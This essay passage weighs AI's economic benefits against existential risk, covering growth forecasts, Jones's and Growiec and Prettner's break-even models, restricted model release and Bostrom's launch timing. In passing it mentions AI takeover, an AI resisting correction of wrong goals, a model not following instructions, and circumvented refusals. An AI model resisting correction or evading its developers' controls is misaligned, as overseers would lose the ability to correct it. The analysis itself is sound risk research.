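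At the other end, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Jones calculates that at 10% a year, incomes would rise more than 50-fold in 40 years, whereas US income per person only doubled in the last 40. Collis, one of the economists behind the chatbot survey, puts Acemoglu's forecast at an extra 0.07 percentage points a year and one from the bank Goldman Sachs at 1.5. Amodei's forecast is therefore more than a hundred times Acemoglu's. The value of Amodei's company depends on such expectations, which is a reason to check his assumptions, though it doesn't make them wrong.

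Estimates of AI's productivity gains depend heavily on whether models keep improving. Merali puts his experimental results into Acemoglu's framework and predicts a gain of about 20% over ten years, some 30 times Acemoglu's figure. The main difference is that Merali assumes models will keep improving at the rate he measured, while Acemoglu assumes their abilities stay fixed.

Korinek and colleagues separate the assumptions more fully. They wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, and they do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

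| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of the work on those tasks is done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one. No assumption differs between these scenarios by more than about a factor of four, but together the differences make GDP gains 20 times as large in the extreme one. At the starting point in mid-2026, AI is used for 10% of the work on 14% of tasks, or 1.4% of all work, which is much lower than in any of the scenarios. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for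 the AI economy* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects models to improve very quickly but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume. If he is right, the second row will rise more slowly than the first.

Even the extreme scenario assumes that AI does only cognitive work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) explains why some growth modellers expect much faster growth. As long as people have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit total output, as code review does in software. If machines could do all of them, growth would depend on how fast the economy could build more computers and robots, and might approach 20% to 30% a year. The fastest growth would therefore require automating every essential task, and technology that automated only some of them would produce far less growth.

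Most forecasters expect something closer to what Acemoglu predicts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was for US growth of 2.5% a year, against official and private baselines of 1.7% to 2.0%. The economists put the chance of extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even if that happened, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, as Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) notes. Only about 5% of the experts' disagreement was about how capable AI would become. They mostly disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so better models may not settle the argument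 until people have used them for some years.

AI's benefits are therefore contested too, but the dispute is about whether they will be modest or transformative in total. Critics of the ferret experiments could reasonably doubt that the work had saved anyone, whereas it is hard to doubt that existing AI models are useful to many people.

### Why diffuse benefits are hard to count

GDP leaves out much of what people gain from a free service. If a chatbot helps someone understand a tenancy agreement, the only effect on GDP may be that it falls by the lawyer's fee she no longer pays. Employers also have trouble measuring the benefits. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with people who build software agents, one of whom said of the extra output, "I also don't know what the delta is worth." Teams looked instead at whether staff stayed longer or had more free time,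 which are real benefits that no measure of output includes.

Some gains also reach people who never use AI, such as taxpayers. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce US federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years.

The benefits are just as easy to overcount. Demirer and colleagues cite research showing that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 as AI writing tools spread, while average quality fell, so valuing the extra books at the old average would exaggerate the gain. Saving one person time may also make more work for others, since a programmer who produces code faster gives colleagues more to review. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and junior staff reported at least one strain from AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take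 on more work.

Promises about AI's future benefits are easy to make and almost impossible to check. "AI will cure cancer", for example, doesn't specify a model, a type of cancer or a date, so disappointing results can't refute it. The claims for the ferret experiments were at least specific enough for critics to ask whether the CDC's decisions had improved. It would be fair to ask AI developers for the same precision when they use a particular benefit to justify a particular model.

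A vague benefit can still have value, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity in advance. It is sensible to multiply a hoped-for benefit by its probability, as the break-even rule already does with the catastrophe.

### How much depends on the next model

The chatbot survey measures what people would lose if every AI tool disappeared. Halting work on more powerful models would leave them the tools they have, so the $183 billion is the benefit of all these tools together, and the next model would add less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools didn't value access significantly more, which suggests that for most users one good chatbot can replace another. The value per user also fell slightly between March and July 2026. But the median had roughly tripled over the previous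 eight months, and the survey can't show how much of that increase came from better models and how much from people learning to use them.

Merali's experiment allows a more direct comparison, since having any model at all raised earnings per minute by 81%, while each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. Suppose a worker completes 100 tasks without AI. In the same time, she completes 181 with AI and about 197 with a model one year newer, so the newer model supplies 16 of the 97 extra tasks, or roughly a sixth. The quality of people's AI-assisted work didn't improve from one generation of models to the next. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming, where autonomous agents meaningfully sped up work only in projects that had not used AI before.

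The fraction grows if we count several future models instead of just the next one. If the 8% trend continued for five years, the worker would complete about 275 tasks, and more than half of her gain would come from models that don't exist yet. The small losses from skipping each release can therefore add up to a large loss if development stops altogether.

In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1,000 and a possible loss of 10,000, the break-even risk fell from 9.1% to about 1% once existing models supplied nine-tenths of the benefit. The exact figure is a little lower, because a catastrophe would also destroy the 900 units that people already had. If existing models carry none of the risk, holding back brings 900 for certain, so going ahead is better only if

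(1 − *p*) × 1,000 − *p* × 10,000 > 900,

which means that *p* must be below 100/11,000, or about 0.9%. A risk of 5% would therefore pass the test if the whole benefit were at stake and fail it badly if only a tenth were.

Whether a tenth is realistic depends on which economic forecast is right. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues allow a rough estimate. In their model, the productivity gain depends on the product of the first three rows of the table below, with the gain per task in logarithms. Holding the range of tasks and the gain per task at their mid-2026 values, while letting the use of AI spread as far as each scenario assumes, gives the gain that existing models could provide. The rest depends on newer models. The table sets the total benefit in the extreme scenario at 1,000 and the loss from a catastrophe at 10,000 in all three scenarios.

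| Scenario | Total benefit | Part that depends on newer models | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0.15% |
| Substantial | 225 | 143 (64%) | 1.4% |
| Extreme | 1,000 | 842 (84%) | 7.7% |

The loss of 10,000 is invented, so only the comparison between the rows is meaningful. The acceptable risk is about 50 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The percentages in the third column are probably too high, because the mid-2026 figures reflect what people had been using AI for, and existing models can do more than that. But people may adopt AI faster if it gets better, and the calculation doesn't count that as a benefit of newer models.

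Both sides need to use the same assumptions about AI progress when they weigh benefits and risks. Someone who argues that the next model adds little is assuming that AI improves slowly, which also makes it less likely to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who expects 10% growth is assuming very capable AI, and Jones suspects that if AI can raise growth that much, the existential risks may also be real. Acemoglu doubts that such systems are close, but he agrees that truly huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at most mental work. If so, the largest benefits depend on the systems people fear most.

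### Purpose-built AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI that is highly intelligent, highly general and highly autonomous all at once. He thinks people can have most of what they want from AI without such systems, by building "Tool AI" that they can control and use for their own purposes. AlphaFold fits this description well, since it far outperforms people on one problem and doesn't take actions in the world. If cures for diseases come from systems like AlphaFold, people could have them whether or not they build general AI, so the cures don't favour either choice.

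The usual reply is that AI is valuable because it is general. Growiec and Prettner class AI with steam engines, electricity and computers as a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and makes other inventions more useful. The chatbot survey supports this, since 83% of users look up information and more than half get help with writing or practical advice. Few of them would have commissioned a separate system for each purpose, and many uses exist only because someone tried the chatbot on an unexpected problem.

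Bottlenecks are another reason to favour general tools, because a narrow tool speeds up one stage of the work and leaves the next as slow as before. In the GitHub study, autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, increased releases by only 10%. Adding agents that could do more of the job brought the gain to 30%.

This reply is stronger against a ban on general models than against Aguirre's proposal. He objects to the combination of all three properties, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but takes no action by itself lacks one of them. His proposal would therefore still allow most of the uses in the survey. Software agents are a harder case. They are useful partly because they work alone, so limiting their autonomy would remove some of the benefit programmers already get. The proposal would certainly rule out the 20% to 30% growth that depends on machines doing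 every essential task. Acemoglu might not mind, since he thinks the better route to large gains is AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before, such as a tool that reliably summarises the best research in a field and lets people question it.

### Restricted release

Developers can also build a general model and withhold its most dangerous functions. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after concluding that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Other customers got a model that refuses advanced cyber requests but still writes, programs and answers questions.

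Most people lose little from the restriction, because they have no wish to break into a computer network. Security staff outside the approved group lose more, because the skills that help an attacker find a weakness also help a defender find it first. Suppose the restriction removes 20 of the 1,000 units of benefit, and unrestricted release carries a 1% risk of losing 10,000 units. The restricted release has the higher expected value if it lowers the risk below about 0.82%. In this example, removing about a fifth of the risk justifies giving up a fiftieth of the benefit, and the restriction would be a bad trade only if the filter were very poor or the initial risk were much smaller.

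A restriction on customers only reduces the risks that come from customers. It works less well if someone finds a way around the refusals, and it does nothing if a thief copies the model or if the model causes harm while its developer is training or testing it. Limiting GPT-6.1 Astra to approved users, for example, would not have made it follow its instructions. In virology, too, the dangerous step is often making the strain, and withholding the methods from publication doesn't make the laboratory any safer.

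## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

The break-even rule needs the benefit and the loss in the same unit, and the units used for AI so far have been invented. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) comes closer to a measurement by expressing both the extra income from AI and the loss from human extinction in years of ordinary consumption, using the value that Americans already place on staying alive. A journal version followed as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

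### When to switch the AI off

Suppose a government can run a powerful AI for *T* years. Each year, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and the AI has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption per person has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀ exp(*gT*), and the probability that humanity has survived is exp(−*δT*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that consumption per person then stays constant forever if humanity survives.

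Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being of someone who consumes *c* in a year, with death counting as zero. The best choice of *T* is the one that maximises

exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀ exp(*gT*)).

Running the AI for one more year costs *δu*(*c*), the chance of extinction times what each person would lose. It gains *gcu*′(*c*), where *gc* is the extra consumption and *u*′(*c*) is the value of each extra unit. Dividing both by *cu*′(*c*) shows that the AI is worth running as long as

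*δv*(*c*) < *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*cu*′(*c*)).

The quantity *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. The time to stop is when consumption reaches the level *c\** at which

*v*(*c\**) = *g*/*δ*.

So if yearly growth is ten times the yearly extinction risk, the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Population size makes no difference, because each additional person increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

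Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States. A typical estimate values the life of a 40-year-old at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and he takes average consumption to be about $40,000 a year.

How quickly *v* rises depends on *risk aversion*, written *γ*, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when *γ* is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3. Economists call the case where *γ* is 1 *log utility*, because well-being then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

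If growth is 10% a year and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10 and *v* has to rise from 6 to 10. With log utility, *v* = 6 + log *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's and log is the natural logarithm. So log *c* has to reach 4, which means consumption has to grow to *e*⁴, or about 55, times today's level. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is exp(−0.4), or 67%. A government with these preferences should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make the survivors 55 times richer. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

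With *γ* at 2, well-being is *u* = 7 − 1/*c* and the value of a year of life is *v* = 7*c* − 1. Because *v* reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, a gain of only 57%, the AI runs for four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

| Risk aversion *γ* | Years of running at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total extinction risk | Years of running at 2% yearly risk |
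|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, with *v* at 6, so the AI should never run. This is true for every value of *γ*, because the AI should start only if the yearly risk is below *g*/6, or about 1.7%. People who agree that *v* is 6 but choose different values of *γ* would therefore agree about whether to start, but disagree, perhaps by decades, about when to stop.

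The answer is sensitive to the two risk rates, which Jones calls "completely made up", and just as sensitive to *v*. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000 per person, which lowers *v* from 6 to about 4.5 ($250,000 divided by $56,000). A 2% yearly risk then becomes acceptable, and with log utility the AI would run for about five years.

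With log utility, halving the yearly risk to 0.5% increases the total risk of extinction, because the government keeps the AI running much longer. At that rate, *v* has to reach 20, so the AI runs for 140 years, consumption rises more than a million-fold, and the total risk comes to 50%. With *γ* at 2, the same change raises the total risk only from about 4% to 5%.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

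In his other model, Jones doesn't need to invent a risk rate. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole risk arrives at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. If *U*₀ is the total value of the future without AI and *U*ₐ its value with AI that turns out safe, adoption is worthwhile if the extinction risk is below

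1 − *U*₀/*U*ₐ.

This is the break-even risk *B*/(*B* + *L*) again. The benefit *B* is *U*ₐ − *U*₀, the improvement from AI, and the loss *L* is *U*₀, everything people would have had without AI.

When *γ* is 2, someone consuming today's average has a well-being of 7 − 1, or 6. If her consumption rose without limit, 1/*c* would approach zero and her well-being would approach 7, so she already has six-sevenths of the most that consumption could give her. Economists call utility with a ceiling like this *bounded*.

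Total future utility, with later years discounted slightly, is 325 units without AI and about 342 with AI that raises growth to 10% a year. The acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI instead produces a *singularity*, which in this model means infinite consumption from the first day, the total rises only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity", which is nearly true for anyone with bounded utility.

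| Risk aversion *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If *γ* is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, as most people probably would. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* adds that people's measured risk aversion is around 1.5 and that investors who follow log utility make very risky bets, possibly because small errors in their probability estimates have such large effects. At *γ* = 1.5, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10% for 10% growth, so even bounded utility can justify a fairly large gamble.

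The acceptable risk is much lower if AI adds less to growth. The forecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. If AI raised growth from 2% to 2.5% and did nothing else, the acceptable risk with *γ* at 2 would be about 0.8%, a sixth of the figure for 10% growth. A developer who quotes the higher threshold is therefore relying on a very optimistic growth forecast.

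### Why longer lives justify more risk than greater wealth

Halving mortality would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If *γ* is 2 or 3, this raises the acceptable risk in the table much more than increasing growth from 10% to infinity does. With *γ* at 2 and growth of 10%, halving mortality raises the value of a safe AI future from 342 units to 458, and the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

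Extra money can only raise a person's well-being from 6 units a year towards 7, but each extra year of life adds the full 6 or 7. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both are chances of dying and a person can trade one directly for the other. The benefits claimed for gain-of-function research are also reductions in the chance of dying. They have never looked large enough to justify much risk, but they don't have the diminishing returns that AI's economic benefits do.

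If AI reduced mortality by a tenth instead of a half, the acceptable risk would still nearly double, from 4.9% to about 9.7%. Lower mortality is probably the best argument for accepting a substantial risk from AI, because it applies to people who are cautious and already rich.

The acceptable risk is 29% only if the medical progress depends on the risky AI. If specialised systems like AlphaFold, which nobody expects to pose a takeover risk, would halve mortality anyway, the future without the risky AI is worth 438 units instead of 325, and the acceptable risk falls to about 4%. Nobody knows how much of the progress would need general AI. The calculation also assumes that mortality halves immediately, but new treatments need trials and take time to reach patients.

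### How much future generations count

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future, and so to the people who would never be born after an extinction, lowers the extinction risk worth taking for gains in wealth alone. When he reduces the rate at which later years lose value, so that the distant future counts for much more, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with *γ* at 2. It would fall to zero if the future didn't lose value at all.

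If mortality is halved, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Extinction would destroy more of what matters, but longer lives would also benefit every later generation. Much of this increase comes from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever.

He also gives a simpler example without that feature, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. If all generations count equally and nothing else changes, the acceptable risk is 50%. The earlier figure of 29% doesn't depend on future births. The calculation gives the same result for people alive today who discount their own future by 1% a year. So the case for taking risks to extend life doesn't require longtermism (the view that the welfare of distant generations matters greatly), though longtermism can strengthen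 it.

### Why another model gives a limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question and reach a far lower figure. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work, and they expect it to take over major decisions as well, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold back growth. In their baseline, *γ* is 1.5, the future loses value at 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. An immediate, one-off risk of extinction is then acceptable only below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and its discussion of the results both support the higher figure.)

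They also consider later disasters, which Jones leaves out. If an AI takeover were certain to lead to extinction at some point, adopting AI would be worthwhile only if extinction came at least 196 years afterwards. An AI might also start with goals that suit people but resist correction when those goals turn out to be wrong. If that led to extinction after 50 years, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of this happening were below about 1.2%, even with almost no immediate risk. If the yearly danger kept rising as people got richer, adoption would never be worthwhile.

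The 0.28% limit is less than a thirtieth of the roughly 10% that Jones's formula gives for the same *γ*, even though Growiec and Prettner assume three times as much growth. The discrepancy comes from different ways of valuing life. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set well-being to zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and derive the value of life from that.

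They don't state the starting level of consumption, but their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. With *γ* at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or roughly $17 million at $40,000 a year, compared with Jones's $250,000. With *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk falls to about one in 87,000, but a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years' consumption, and few if any people behave as though it were worth that much.

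If people today consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the limit in the baseline would be about 6%. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes, the limit would be about 16%, which is higher than his own figure mainly because growth is 30% instead of 10%. The low limit therefore results from how the model measures consumption, and is poor evidence that people would reject a risk of, say, 1%. Growiec and Prettner have a stronger case that bounded utility makes people much more cautious than log utility, under which their limit is 45%.

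Their other main result is less affected by this objection. They ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to be certain of a good outcome. They calculate this only for log utility, because with a higher *γ* people would either reject the AI or give up almost everything they have. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption. Under log utility, a year of life in this model is worth only about 11 years' consumption, and using Jones's figure of 6 would lower the share people give up only to about 80%.

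A payment of 87.5% is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year. After about seven years, consumption would be eight times as high, so people could pay the 87.5% and still live as well as they do today. The payment also removes the risk completely, which no real safety programme could guarantee. People in the same scenario would pay about 25% of their consumption if they faced a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later.

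### Gains and dangers in the same future

Both papers compare a world with powerful AI to a world without it, but nobody knows yet whether AI will become that powerful. If the largest gains and the extinction risk go together, as Jones suspects, the threshold applies to the risk in a world where AI becomes that powerful.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that AI becomes capable enough to bring 10% growth, and that it then has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Otherwise, AI changes nothing. Going ahead is not worth the risk, because the growth comes only in the case where the chance of extinction is 10%, about twice the 4.9% limit. The overall chance of extinction is 1%, which is below the limit only because it averages in the cases where AI brings no growth.

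Forecasts of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe can be misleading. Growiec and Prettner cite a figure of 0.38% from skilled forecasters and show one way of arriving at it. In their illustration, AI that can do all valuable work has a 20% chance of arriving, a takeover has a 10% chance of happening if it does, and extinction has a 19% chance of following a takeover. The forecasters may have had other numbers in mind, but someone can give a very low overall estimate and still think that the AI in these models would be extremely dangerous.

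Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both figures are at or above his 4.9% limit when *γ* is 2, and well below his 29% limit with halved mortality. If some of the researchers allowed for the chance that very powerful AI never arrives, their estimates assuming it does arrive would be higher.

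### One person standing in for everyone

The models describe one typical person who receives an average share of the gains. Real people differ in risk aversion and wealth, and Jones's model implies that poorer people would accept more risk for the same growth. The people who decide may not be typical either. Jones told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner have the same worry about the heads of AI companies and political leaders, who may also feel that competition forces them to go ahead. If a few people with a *γ* of 1 decide for a population whose *γ* is 2, they could accept seven times as much risk as the population would want.

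The typical person also sees no difference between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population, because her own chance of dying is the same. Jones admits that many people consider extinction worse, and that this would lower his limits. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary reason for treating the two differently: a population can replace individual deaths through births but cannot recover if everyone dies. The objection is serious for AI but matters less for gain-of-function research, where most people survive even in the worst estimates.

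They also note that *γ* in these models both describes how people spread their spending over time and determines how much extinction risk they will accept. Economists have good evidence about how people save and their attitudes to ordinary financial risks, but nobody has observed a population choosing whether to risk extinction. The values of *γ* and *v* are therefore better supported than the invented risk rates, though applying them to extinction is a long extrapolation.

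### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A risk low enough to accept may still be well worth reducing. Jones assumes that development will continue and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. At the same $10 million value of life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US GDP per head of about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

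How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low figures, with an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years' consumption. Their product is 0.018, so even with these figures the country should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

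His baseline is more optimistic about what safety work can do. It assumes a 1% risk over the next ten years and that safety work could remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. If an equally large group of future people also counts, the best annual spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

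The inputs are guesses, so Jones runs the calculation 10 million times with different values for the main ones. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in 33% of them it is zero, because the risk is very small or the money does too little to reduce it. In the baseline, for instance, it would be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

Effectiveness is the hardest of these inputs to defend. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has two worst cases in mind. In one, someone uses AI to create something like a supervirus. In the other, a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, perhaps unintentionally. Security measures that stop people from misusing AI may do nothing to control the AI itself, so a single figure for effectiveness covers very different kinds of work.

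Actual spending is far below any of the positive answers. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The field has grown since then, but 1% of US GDP would be about $280 billion a year. The first few billion dollars would probably do much more good than the last, because only so many people know how to do this research and training more takes years.

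## What a delay costs and what it can buy

Waiting can also reduce a risk. People lose only the benefits they would have gained during a pause, so whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how large those benefits are and how far the risk falls in the meantime.

### Benefits lost and benefits postponed

The hoped-for benefit of the ferret experiments would come mostly during the next flu pandemic. A one-year pause that delayed a finding by a year would lead to more deaths only if the pandemic arrived in that year. Natural pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the chance of that is about one in 30. If the finding would save 1,750 lives, as in the rough estimate for 2009, the pause would lead to about 58 expected deaths. That is far below the 1,700 or more expected deaths that Lipsitch and Inglesby attribute to a year's work at one laboratory, but far above the 0.04 that follows from Fouchier's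 figures. A pause would do more harm if it also stopped work that can't wait, such as making vaccine viruses grow faster.

If development of more powerful AI paused, people would keep the tools they have and miss only the improvements, whose value depends on the forecast. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 32% to GDP by 2030, or roughly 8 percentage points a year. A one-month delay to that growth would leave the economy about 0.7% smaller. For the United States that is nearly $190 billion a year, of which about $160 billion depends on newer models. In the modest scenario, the same calculation gives about $3 billion. Each further month of delay adds about the same amount.

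Lost income of this kind is mostly a postponed benefit, since people who wait a year for a better model still get it. But if the benefit is a cure, people who die of the disease during that year never get it.

### Deaths during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or more than 5 million a month. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) treats these deaths as the main harm of delay. He hopes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could prevent most of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

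His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability *p* that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *p* must be below 97%. Almost all of that tolerance comes from the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be one in three.

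The choice looks different if people can wait for safety research to lower the risk. Let *P* be the current risk of a launch and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 2.5%, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, which is 1/1,400. Waiting a little longer improves everyone's chance of surviving the launch, but some people die first. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that the two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

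*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The starting risk affects how long this takes, but not the level of risk at which to launch. The table shows the formula's results for a few cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from a starting risk of 20% | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
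| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If safety research achieves very little, the deaths during a delay outweigh the small reduction in launch risk, so waiting is pointless. If it works very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense when research progresses at a moderate rate. Even after waiting nine years, someone following this rule would accept a 19% chance of killing everyone.

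In one version of the model, Bostrom counts each extra year of life for less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This lengthens the wait, and discounting future years usually does too. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

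A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would greatly reduce the risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom estimates that if the rate of age-related decline were going to fall by 90% within five years, people would face the same risk of death during a 50-year delay as they now do during a delay of less than ten years.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest once that system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. Developers shouldn't fix the length of the pause in advance. They can launch early if the system keeps passing its safety tests, but should wait if it keeps failing.

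### Replies, and the view from future generations

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits the paper's advice to develop AI quickly better than its advice to pause before deployment. In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration even though its calculation works by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". In what appears to be his own reply, Bostrom concedes that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but says it may still be one part of a more plausible view and so worth working out separately.

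The 97% limit also doesn't account for who lives and who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *p* to stand for the expected fraction of the population killed. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave each survivor 1,400 years would still raise average life expectancy, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Hardly anyone would call that an improvement. The limit shows only when a launch would raise the average, not whether the risk is acceptable.

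The largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. The version posted for discussion opens with a note that Bostrom had planned to include them but left them out for length. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considers them, and it supports much more patience. As Bostrom now summarises it, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Suppose humanity could have a good future lasting a billion years. A year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future, so lowering the extinction risk by just one in a million would justify waiting a thousand years. The two papers are consistent because they count different people. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, already lists concern for present people as a reason for speed.

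Even on this view, waiting is risky, because some other disaster could end humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the risk of deploying AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. To estimate how much longer this view favors waiting, we can use the formula above, replacing the 2.5% yearly death rate with an invented 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes and ignoring the danger after a successful launch. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of 8 months, and the acceptable risk at launch is about 0.9% instead of 19%.

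### Learning before an irreversible step

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast a society should adopt a technology while it is still learning how harmful the technology is. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that adoption should be gradual in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because some harm is irreversible and a society that adopts quickly may learn about the danger too late to avoid it.

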